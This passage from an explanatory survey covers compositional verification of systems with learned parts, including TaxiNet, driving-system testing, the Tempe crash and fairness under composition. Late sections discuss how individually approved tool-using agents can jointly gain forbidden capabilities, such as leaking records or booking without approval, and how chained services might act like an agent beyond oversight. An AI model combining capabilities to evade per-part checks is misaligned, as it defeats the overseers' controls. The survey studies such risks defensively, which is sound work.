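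A more practical test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun refers to the first. The sentences that guided the search always paired people of opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they chose the pronoun based on the second name. An engineer who relied on such a circuit would have predicted failures that the model doesn't have, and could also miss real ones.

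Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Freezing thousands of nodes changes what the remaining ones do, and a search that looks only for small circuits with good scores will favor circuits that benefit from this change. His version set nodes to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made the problem worse.

### Penalties and routing

Another way to impose modules is to choose the clusters in advance and penalise links between them. Training then minimises

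task error + λ × (strength of links between clusters ÷ strength of all links),

where a larger λ makes separation more important. Filan and colleagues found that training methods of this general kind made simple networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used a similar loss on image classifiers and small language models. The clusters in existing models were heavily entangled, while their training produced more separate ones with smaller circuits.

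Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which part of a network learns from particular examples, rather than how the network is wired. Normally, every training example adjusts weights throughout the network. With routing, the developer marks certain examples, such as texts on a dangerous subject, and lets them adjust only a chosen region. Deleting that region after training removes much of the network's ability in that subject. The method worked even when the developers marked only some of the relevant examples.

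Routing restricts which weights an example can change, but signals can still pass freely between regions when the network runs. The rest of the network may come to depend on the chosen region, or learn part of the same ability from unmarked examples. Deleting a region and measuring what remains therefore gives good evidence about the effects of that deletion, but it doesn't establish that there is an interface between the region and the rest of the network.

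### What sparse or separate parts do for a proof

There is direct evidence that sparsity makes neural networks easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) trained small image classifiers with fewer non-zero weights, which alone made some previously infeasible proofs feasible. Training more neurons to stay on one side of zero made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. The proofs were of local robustness for the whole network, so they benefited from simpler arithmetic and didn't depend on any interpretation of the network's parts.

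A verifier can treat two clusters as separate networks if every link between them is exactly zero and they share no other channel. If the links are merely small, the verifier has to bound their combined effect. For example, a thousand links of strength 0.001, each carrying a signal of at most 1, can shift a neuron's input by 1 if their effects all have the same sign. A training penalty that weakens each link can therefore leave the verifier with much the same problem.

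The readable circuits have such links too. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 links to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 links, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account add 1,217. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average tests the circuit when those other links carry typical values. To turn the circuit into a contract, someone would have to state the full range of values those links can carry and prove that the circuit gives the right answer for all of them.

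## Combining evidence that holds only with some probability

Engineers can test many learned parts but can't prove that they always meet their contracts. Testing gives an error rate for each part, and engineers must combine these rates into a claim about the whole system.

Suppose a car's detector misses an obstacle in one frame out of 1,000 and must be right in 100 frames in a row. The probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so the probability of at least one miss is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, however the misses are related. If they are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.095. If they always coincide, so that the detector misses the obstacle in either all 100 frames or none, the probability is only 0.001.

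Correlation has the opposite effect on redundant sensors. Suppose the car has two sensors with the same miss rate and is in danger only if both miss the same frame:

| How the misses are related | At least one miss in 100 frames | Both sensors miss a given frame |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0.1 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.095 | 0.000001 |
| They always coincide | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The effect of correlation therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If the car with one detector crashes only after five misses in a row, independent misses would cause a crash in about one in 10<sup>13</sup> stretches of 100 frames, compared with one in 1,000 if all the misses in a stretch coincide.

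The union bound also grows with the number of steps. The proof about the crosswind car covers any number of steps because the network always meets its contract. If engineers knew only that the network breaks the contract on at most one step in 1,000, the bound would reach 1 after 1,000 steps and they could conclude nothing from it.

### Why redundant parts fail together

Two sensors can fail together even if neither affects the other, because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose 1% of frames are foggy, and each sensor misses 10% of foggy frames and no others. Each sensor therefore misses one in 1,000 frames overall. Even if their misses are independent within the fog, both miss the same frame at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 frames. That is 100 times the rate an engineer would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

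Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured this overlap on 187,544 objects in recorded street scenes. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector, which measures distance with laser pulses. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the LiDAR detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21.3% of the objects, but both missed 31.2%. Many of these objects were far away, which makes them hard for both detectors. Within 10 metres, both missed 5.2% of objects, still well above the 2.9% expected if the misses were independent. These numbers would change with a different pair of detectors.

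Shared software can also cause channels to fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that delayed data or a calibration error can corrupt the combined picture while each sensor still appears healthy. Two channels whose designs have different weaknesses may fail together less often than independent ones would. But according to *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, engineers are unlikely to be certain that this is true of a particular pair.

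Multiplying probabilities is justified in one case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, backed up by a channel B that is simple enough to be perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, the probability of a system failure is at most A's failure rate times the probability that B is imperfect, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that B is perfect, the probability of a system failure is at most one in 100,000. A small verified program that stops a car could serve as B, but a second neural network could not, because nobody could credibly claim that it is perfect. The two figures must also come from separate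 evidence, since a misunderstood requirement could make both too optimistic.

### Replacing a network with a table of error rates

A probabilistic abstraction replaces a camera and its neural network with a table that lists, for each state of the system, the probability of each output the network might give. Watson, Alur and colleagues made such tables for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aeroplane's position and heading on a taxiway, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided positions into five zones and headings into three, which gives 15 states, then ran the network on labelled images from each state and counted its outputs. If 90 of 100 images from one state produce the correct output and 10 produce a particular wrong one, the entries are 0.9 and 0.1. The network can be any size because the table depends only on its outputs.

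The controller and the plane's motion follow known rules, so each report leads to a known next state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s, y) over all reports y that lead from s to s′,

where α(s, y) is the table's entry for report y in state s. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A model checker can then calculate how likely the plane is to stray too far from the centre line.

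The table's entries are estimates. If the network never makes a certain error in 100 images, its entry is 0, but the true rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore uses the counts to calculate a confidence interval for the plane's safety. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) instead puts an interval in each entry of the table, and the model checker assumes the worst values the intervals allow.

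The chain also draws the error at each step independently, a weakness that more images can't fix. A shadow across the taxiway could cause the same wrong report for many frames in a row, but the chain would treat these as unrelated errors and give the sequence far too low a probability.

### Splitting a journey into scenarios

Some errors persist because of a lasting condition, such as darkness, so Watson and colleagues make a separate table for each condition. TaxiNet gets the heading right in 91.25% of bright images but 53.87% of dark ones.

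They define a scenario as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, and summarise each scenario once. The summary has a list b, with the probability of an error from each starting state, and a table A, with the probabilities of ending in each state without an error. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

A = A<sub>1</sub>A<sub>2</sub> and b = b<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub>.

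For example, suppose a scenario that starts in state 1 ends in error with probability 0.2, in state 1 with probability 0.6, and in state 2 with probability 0.2. If it starts in state 2, it ends in error with probability 0.1. Running it twice in a row from state 1 gives an error probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

For TaxiNet, each scenario lasted 20 steps. The plane had at least a 90% chance of starting near the centre line and pointing straight ahead:

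| Lighting in the two scenarios | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table's estimates are about ten times too pessimistic for a bright taxiway and much too optimistic for a dark one. Splitting the journey also saves computation. Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, and combining them takes almost no extra time, whereas calculating the errors for 64 bright scenarios in a row without summaries took 482 seconds.

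If nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the probability distribution of starting states. When the distribution satisfies φ, every scenario must have an error probability of at most ε, and the distribution of states after error-free runs must satisfy φ again. The probability of an error in k scenarios, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. The formula has the same form as the one for independent events, but it doesn't assume independence, because ε bounds the probability of an error among runs that have had none so far.

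The smallest ε reported for any mixture of bright and dark scenarios is 0.306, so the bound reaches 97% after ten scenarios. The rule is more useful when part of the journey is nearly free of errors. In a second case study, a simulated race car had an ε of 0 on straight track, so the bound stays at 0 however long the straight is. The car's controller always knew which kind of track it was on. Watson and colleagues also caution against taking the exact probabilities too seriously, because both models are highly simplified.

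### Reusing simulations

A driving simulator has too many possible states for such tables. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) instead combine the results of simulated drives. They added their method to VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI systems in simulation, and tested it on a neural driving controller. They simulated straight roads, intersections, roundabouts and curves separately, then estimated how the controller would perform on routes that combine them.

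The method must also split the specification. One rule allows at most one near-stop on a route. A near-stop at an intersection breaks this rule only if there was one earlier on the route, so the method evaluates each intersection run both with and without an earlier near-stop. It then weights the two results by how often cars reach the intersection in each case.

The speeds and positions of cars in the intersection simulations must also match those of cars leaving the straight road. If a certain speed is twice as common among cars leaving the road as among cars starting the simulations, the runs at that speed count double. This correction assumes that the controller responds only to the current state. It also requires the simulations to include the speeds and positions at which cars leave the road, because weighting can't make up for a situation that nobody simulated.

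Pomalapally and colleagues compared the method with simulations of complete routes for 28 combinations of a route and a specification, using 1,000 runs of each complete route and 1,000 of each road type. The two estimates differed by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 11.6 at most. Each whole-route figure has a margin of error of up to about 3 points, so chance explains some of the difference. But for the two safety rules on routes with a fixed order, the combined estimate was too favourable in nine of ten cases, by up to 7.8 points. These ten estimates share many of the same runs, so they aren't independent, but they still give engineers reason not to assume that the errors are on the safe side.

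In 15 minutes, the method produced 14.6 times as many runs as whole-route simulation, partly because its runs are shorter and different road types can be simulated in parallel. When both methods had the same computing time for a route, their estimates were about equally close to the results of their own longer tests. The method saves computing time mainly by letting engineers reuse the same runs for every new route, whereas whole-route testing needs new runs each time.

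### When the rest of the system changes the inputs

These weights correct for a problem in combining tests of separate parts. A part's measured error rate applies only to the mix of inputs in its test, and the rest of the system may supply a different mix. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of obstacles when the car is in the middle of its lane and 5% when it is near the edge. If 1% of the test images come from near the edge, the measured miss rate is about 0.15%. If the controller then lets the car spend 20% of its time there, the rate rises to 1.08%. The union bound can't correct this error because it uses the measured rate as an input.

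A table with a separate row for each state, like TaxiNet's, accounts for the plane spending more time in difficult states, but not for changes in the images within a state, such as those caused by wet tarmac. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks for such changes by collecting new data where the system will operate and calculating the probability that the new error rates fall within the original table's intervals.

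In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The original model guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs. When Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the estimates, actual success fell from 100% to 50.5%, and a larger error reduced it to 2.5%. Their confidence that the model still applied was 65–78% without the added error and 0 in all ten cases with it. They left out smaller errors because they could not clearly classify the results. The confidence score is the median over all states, so it could stay high even if the model were wrong in nearly half of them.

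### Joining proofs, tests and operating records

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines several kinds of evidence in one such argument. Each piece of evidence has to be expressed as a claim that a contract holds in at least a fraction p of runs, with confidence c. A valid proof gives p = 1. Tests give a lower limit on p, and engineers can enter an assumption with whatever values they think they can justify. If two contracts hold in fractions p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of runs, both hold together in at least a fraction p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> − 1, which is the union bound again. For example, if perception is accurate in 96% of runs and the brakes work in 99%, both hold in at least 95%.

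Both fractions must be taken over the same distribution of runs. A benchmark score usually can't enter this calculation, because it doesn't measure how often a contract holds in the system's own environment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists combining evidence among the open problems for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

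Proofs are particularly useful for reducing the cases that engineers have to test. In Vin and colleagues' first example, a car brakes automatically using the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if the air is clear. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera is badly wrong. Both apply in 35% of the simulated situations, so engineers can run all their tests on the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, the car provably kept its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, compared with 91.55% when the tests covered the whole system at once. For a drone, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the car by hand, but Claude Code wrote the drone's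 in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them.

The tool multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption matters little here, because two results with 99.9% confidence give about 99.8% whether engineers multiply them or use the union bound, which doesn't require independence. Neither calculation accounts for a faulty simulator shared by all the tests, and the guarantees apply only to the simulated car and drone.

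Records of real driving don't depend on the simulator, but they accumulate slowly. After n miles without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, if the miles are independent and conditions stay the same. Showing that the rate is below one failure per 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without a failure.

Engineers can reduce this distance by using what they already know from development. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that high initial confidence could make the required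 mileage feasible. The safety claim then depends heavily on that confidence, and engineers must not count the tests that justified it again as new evidence.

The records may also lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, it raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. A log that records only the number of failures would look the same if all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when engineers try to use the data conservatively.

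A more detailed log can still leave it unclear whether an intervention was necessary. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the braking. Engineers have to simulate that case, so even evidence from real driving can depend partly on a simulator.

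## Finding harmful combinations of parts that pass alone

A system can fail even when each of its parts meets its own requirement when tested alone. This is called an emergent failure. Telephone engineers met this problem in the early 1990s, when networks began to combine features and equipment from many companies. For example, call forwarding sends a call to another number when the line is busy, while call waiting plays a tone so that the customer can answer the second call. Each works as intended alone, but if a customer has both, a second call triggers two incompatible responses. Engineers call this kind of emergent failure a feature interaction.

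Kästner and colleagues give a similar example with two plug-ins for a blog. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plug-in runs first, it changes the end of the weather tag, so the weather plug-in no longer recognises it. Running the plug-ins in the other order solves the problem, but it is hard to see how a better contract for either one could have prevented it. A contract that required the author's original text as input would stop anyone from using two such plug-ins together, while one that allowed for any change by other plug-ins could guarantee almost nothing about the author's text.

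Parts can also interact outside the software. In the house with separate programs for heating, a fan and windows, the fan may blow warm air from the heater out of an open window. A diagram of the software shows no link between the programs because they exchange no messages. The devices may also compete for electricity, and a smart switch may cut the power to a heater that another program has just turned on.

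### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data. The system had reported no faults during the trip.

To predict where an object would go, the software used its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the object's class changed, the software discarded the past positions. It changed the woman's class many times:

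| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
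| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave her no alert when the delay began, and she was looking down while her phone streamed a television show. After the delay, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

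Most of the lost time came before the delay. When the system first detected the woman, the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. A steady deceleration of about 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, and the system could brake at up to 7 m/s². By the time the delay began, the car could no longer avoid her within the system's limits.

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

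The crash is only partly an example of correct parts failing together, because the classifier was wrong and the designers had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But a learned classifier will sometimes be wrong, and discarding the history made the path prediction worse every time the class changed. A contract for the prediction software would have had to include the assumption that classes stay stable, and engineers could then have tested the classifier against it. Uber later changed the software to keep the history.

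Designers can also prepare for conflicts that they haven't identified. Kästner and colleagues note that if cruise control, the map and emergency braking suggest different speeds, the car can always choose the lowest. Similarly, the car could always apply the hardest braking that either of two systems requests. But it would then brake for false alarms from both systems, which is the problem that Uber's delay was meant to reduce.

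### How often driving modules fail together

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for the modules responsible for simulated crashes of Pylot, an open-source driving system. They judged each module by the inputs it had actually received, so they did not blame the prediction module for an obstacle that the perception module had misplaced. In 126 of the 363 collisions produced by two existing testing tools, only one of the four main modules had made an error. The other 237 (65%) could not be attributed to a single module, typically because several had made errors.

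They also added random errors to one module at a time during 100 normally safe drives. The smallest errors caused a failure in 1% to 3% of drives, and the largest in 19% to 45%. The rest of the system can therefore tolerate many errors in a single module. This doesn't prove that the 237 collisions needed a combination of errors, because one of the errors might have been enough alone. Someone would have to correct the errors one at a time and replay each crash to find out.

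A module can also cause trouble by giving the right answer late. If a driving system receives 10 laser scans per second, it drops any scan that takes more than 100 milliseconds to process. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) altered scans so that the obstacle detectors in the driving systems Apollo and Autoware reported more objects. This increased the average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped scans by 9%, and significantly changed the predicted paths of other road users. Testing the detector's accuracy on single scans would not reveal these effects. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) surveys work on such timing problems and finds that each effort strengthens one layer, but no combination yet guarantees the safety of the whole system.

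Repair records give a lower estimate of how common interaction faults are. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) classifies 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, and attributes 6.5% of the repair patterns to module integration. The figure is 12.4% for Apollo alone. Another 13.6% corrected how data passes through the system, which can also involve several modules. However, a repair's category may hide an interaction. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software in which failures often spanned several components even when the repair changed only one file. Repair records also omit interaction faults nobody has found.

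Removing the modules doesn't necessarily make a system safer. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares modular autopilots with "end-to-end" ones, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. The end-to-end systems failed much more often than the modular ones in situations that weren't especially dangerous.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) presents a small formal model of the problem for AI agents that use tools. A rule S → T means that an agent with every capability in S also gains every capability in T. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A plus everything gained by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

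Spera's main theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof needs three capabilities, u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule, {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} → {f}. Then

cl({u<sub>1</sub>}) = {u<sub>1</sub>}, cl({u<sub>2</sub>}) = {u<sub>2</sub>}, but cl({u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>}) = {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, f}.

For example, u<sub>1</sub> might be reading private records, u<sub>2</sub> sending messages to outsiders, and f leaking the records. The counterexample depends on a rule with two prerequisites. If every rule needed only one, anything obtainable from the union of two safe sets would be obtainable from one of them alone, so the union would always be safe.

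A simple program can calculate the closure. It gives each rule a counter of missing prerequisites, reduces the counter when one of them becomes available, and applies the rule when the counter reaches zero. The running time is proportional to the total size of the rules. Spera's example is a travel service that starts with two capabilities:

| Step | New capabilities | What makes them available |
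|---|---|---|
| Start | Understand the request; look up the customer's profile | Given |
| 1 | Search flights; search hotels; check visa rules | The request |
| 2 | Find the best price | The profile and both searches |
| 3 | Book a flight; book a hotel | The price, and for the flight also the visa check |
| 4 | Issue an itinerary; quote for insurance; suggest activities | The bookings |
| 5 | Offer a discounted package | Both bookings and the insurance |

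Suppose the company forbids its agents from booking anything without a person's approval. An agent that can only understand requests can't get past step 1, and an agent that can only look up profiles gains nothing. Each agent passes when checked alone, but together they can book a flight.

The theorem rules out any method that approves parts one by one and then lets people combine them freely. Spera also says that better component design cannot fix the failure, and that an architecture that validates components individually has no formal guarantee. This is too strong if the validation includes contracts. The first travel agent's contract could state that the agent is safe only if no partner can look up profiles. The second agent violates that assumption, so a check of the combination would reject the pair. Spera's own remedy also involves checking the combination. A group of agents is unsafe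 exactly when its joint capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. The same effect appears in logic programming from the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine permissions that are harmless on their own. Spera claims only to have made the effect precise and usable for AI agents. He works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods, so he has a commercial interest in their adoption.

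Two of the other theorems are wrong. The first is that capabilities never add more together than the sum of what they add separately. But in the three-capability example, u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> each add one capability alone and three together. The second is that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast method. But a program can decide it quickly by calculating the closure of the whole set, then the closure with each member removed in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder because there can be exponentially many of them. Neither mistake affects the main theorem.

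Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public datasets and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). Results for two further datasets were still pending. Most of these dependencies reflect ordinary work. For example, comparing prices requires both a flight search and a hotel search. A model with only one-to-one links would therefore misdescribe many tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them are dangerous.

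### Fair parts and unfair results

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives a second exact example, using a definition of fairness under which similar people must have similar chances of a positive outcome. For two people u and v, the difference between their chances, |p<sub>u</sub> − p<sub>v</sub>|, must be at most D(u, v), which measures how much they differ for a particular task.

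Suppose a website has room for one advert, and a grocer outbids an employer whenever both bid. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each with probability 0.5. Ana buys more groceries, so the grocer bids for her with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2. Each advertiser is fair by its own measure, but Ana sees the job advert with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1, and Ben with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4.

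Dwork and Ilvento prove that such a case exists for any two tasks on which people differ, whatever rule decides between competing bids. It can be avoided if the website first picks one advertiser at random, regardless of who is visiting, and only that advertiser decides whether to bid. If both advertisers are equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advert 25% of the time. However, the advertising space is empty more often, because the website shows Ana an advert 65% of the time instead of 90%, and Ben 35% instead of 60%.

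Whether a combination counts as unfair can depend on the definition. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of admission to each college, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. The average is 75% in both groups. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 93.75% of group B gets into at least one, compared with 87.5% of group A. The combination now violates a rule that requires equal group averages, although the differences between individuals have shrunk. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts which look unfair alone can form a fair system, so one part failing a test doesn't show that the whole system is unfair.

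### Whether interpretability and alignment survive composition

Some AI safety researchers apply the same reasoning to less exact properties, such as interpretability. They argue that engineers understand the small pieces of a neural network, down to the transistors it runs on, and know how to connect those pieces into a processor, a program and a training run. Yet engineers don't understand what the trained network is doing. A system can therefore be hard to interpret even when people understand its pieces.

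A similar argument applies to tools, meaning systems that do what a user directs and pursue no goals of their own. Transistors are tools in this sense. If an AI that pursues goals is possible, someone can build it from transistors, so a system made entirely of tools need not be a tool. Overseeing every logic gate would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program, because no single gate does anything suspicious.

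An organisation of well-meaning people can do harm that none of them intended because nobody understands all of it, and a system of aligned AI agents could do the same. Very capable agents might avoid this by predicting how their own actions affect the whole system, but agents limited enough for people to oversee easily probably couldn't. This is a problem for plans to make AI safe by splitting its work into many small tasks and checking each one, because the smaller the tasks, the more the system's behaviour depends on how they fit together.

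These arguments show that good parts can combine into a bad system, but some combinations keep the parts' good properties, and engineers can choose those. For example, choosing an advertiser before asking for bids preserves fairness, and the crosswind car's contract preserves safety for every network that satisfies it. The second premise of the interpretability argument is also open to dispute, because training sets the strength of every connection in a network, and engineers understand the training procedure much better than the resulting wiring. That objection doesn't apply to systems whose connections people designed, where the disagreement is mainly about interfaces. Those who expect networks of overseen agents to stay safe tend to think language is a good enough interface between the agents, while critics answer that it loses too much information.

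In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler made the best-known case for building advanced AI from separate parts. He proposed a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component. New services could cover new tasks, so general abilities would not require a single agent with long-term goals. One service could propose plans and another criticise them, while people decided which to carry out. But if someone connects a planning service to one that acts, and feeds the results into the next plan, the loop may behave like an agent even though each service stops after its own task. The safety of the design therefore depends on who may connect the services and which connections the system permits.

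### Searching for dangerous combinations

The simplest search is to inspect each pair of parts to see whether they use the same resource, change the same quantity or have conflicting goals. Kästner and colleagues say that this is common practice and often works without formal specifications. A version of Apollo contained 18 learned models, which make 153 pairs. They also make 816 groups of three and, in total, 262,125 groups of two or more, which is too many to inspect by hand.

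If engineers can write down what each capability makes possible, a closure calculation covers groups of every size at once, so it can find a harmful chain through five agents as easily as one through two. But it uses only the rules they supply. A model of the three household programs would need a rule for how warm air moves, and an engineer who thought of that rule would already have found much of the problem.

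Hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask four questions about how it could be unsafe. For the brakes of the Tempe car, the answers might include these:

| Question about the brake command | Possible scenario |
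|---|---|
| Could it be missing when needed? | Changes of class hide the fact that a person is crossing |
| Could it be harmful when given? | A false alarm makes the car brake hard in traffic |
| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The one-second delay uses up the remaining time |
| Could it stop too soon or last too long? | A new class makes the danger seem to be over, and the car releases the brakes |

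The analysts then look for causes, including cases where every component works as designed. The diagram for this car would show three possible sources of braking: Uber's software, Volvo's software and the operator. It would also show that Uber's software switched off Volvo's and that the operator received no signal when the delay began. These connections are easy to see after the crash. With STPA, analysts can look for them systematically beforehand, but the method doesn't calculate probabilities, and the result depends on how well the diagram matches the real system.

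Combinatorial testing requires less insight into the causes. The tester lists the settings that might matter, such as weather, speed and software options, and chooses tests that together include every combination of values for any small group of settings. Each test covers many combinations. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible configurations, but six well-chosen tests include all four combinations of every pair of switches.

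The cost rises steeply with the size of the combinations. These figures are for 20 settings with ten values each:

| What the tests must include | Number of combinations | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 19,000 | 100 |
| Every group of three | 1.14 million | 1,000 |
| Every group of six | 38.8 billion | 1 million |
| All 20 settings together | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |

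Each additional setting in a combination multiplies the minimum number of tests by ten. Adding more settings to the list requires far fewer extra tests, because for combinations of a fixed size the number of tests needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of settings. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that no failure in the software they studied required more than six conditions at once, and that one or two were usually enough.

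Driving is harder to cover because speed and distance vary continuously. Testers have to divide them into ranges, and a failure may occur in only a small part of one range. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that most simulated failures came from particular combinations of values, and few from a single extreme value such as a very short time to collision. Some of these combinations looked safe when judged by time to collision.

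When full coverage would take too many tests, a program can use the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to whole cars. In its opening example, an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle, but two automated cars on the same courses collide because each reacts to the other. The paper's tool, EVITA, favours scenarios in which as few cars as possible make each other change plans in many different ways. On Apollo, it found 53 collisions of 14 distinct kinds. An earlier tool that searched directly for collisions and other violations triggered about as many interactions but found only 30 collisions of four kinds.

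EVITA took about 30 seconds per scenario in its faster simulator. At that speed, one machine would need almost a year to run the million tests that cover every group of six settings. A guided search can find serious failures much sooner, but it doesn't count the combinations it has ruled out, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the parts are safe together.

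## Testing systems made of several language-model agents

Suppose a group of language-model agents does a task in ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the result and the errors are independent, the group succeeds in 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, of its runs. A checker that repairs 80% of the errors after each step lowers the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, which raises the group's success rate to 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%.

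A checker can also introduce errors. If this one spoils 1% of the correct steps, the error rate per step is almost 2% and the group succeeds only 82% of the time. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell whether a step is right. For the crosswind car, a contract determines whether each output of the network is right. Agents usually send each other ordinary text, and no program enforces what the text means, so engineers mostly test the whole group and study the transcripts of failed runs.

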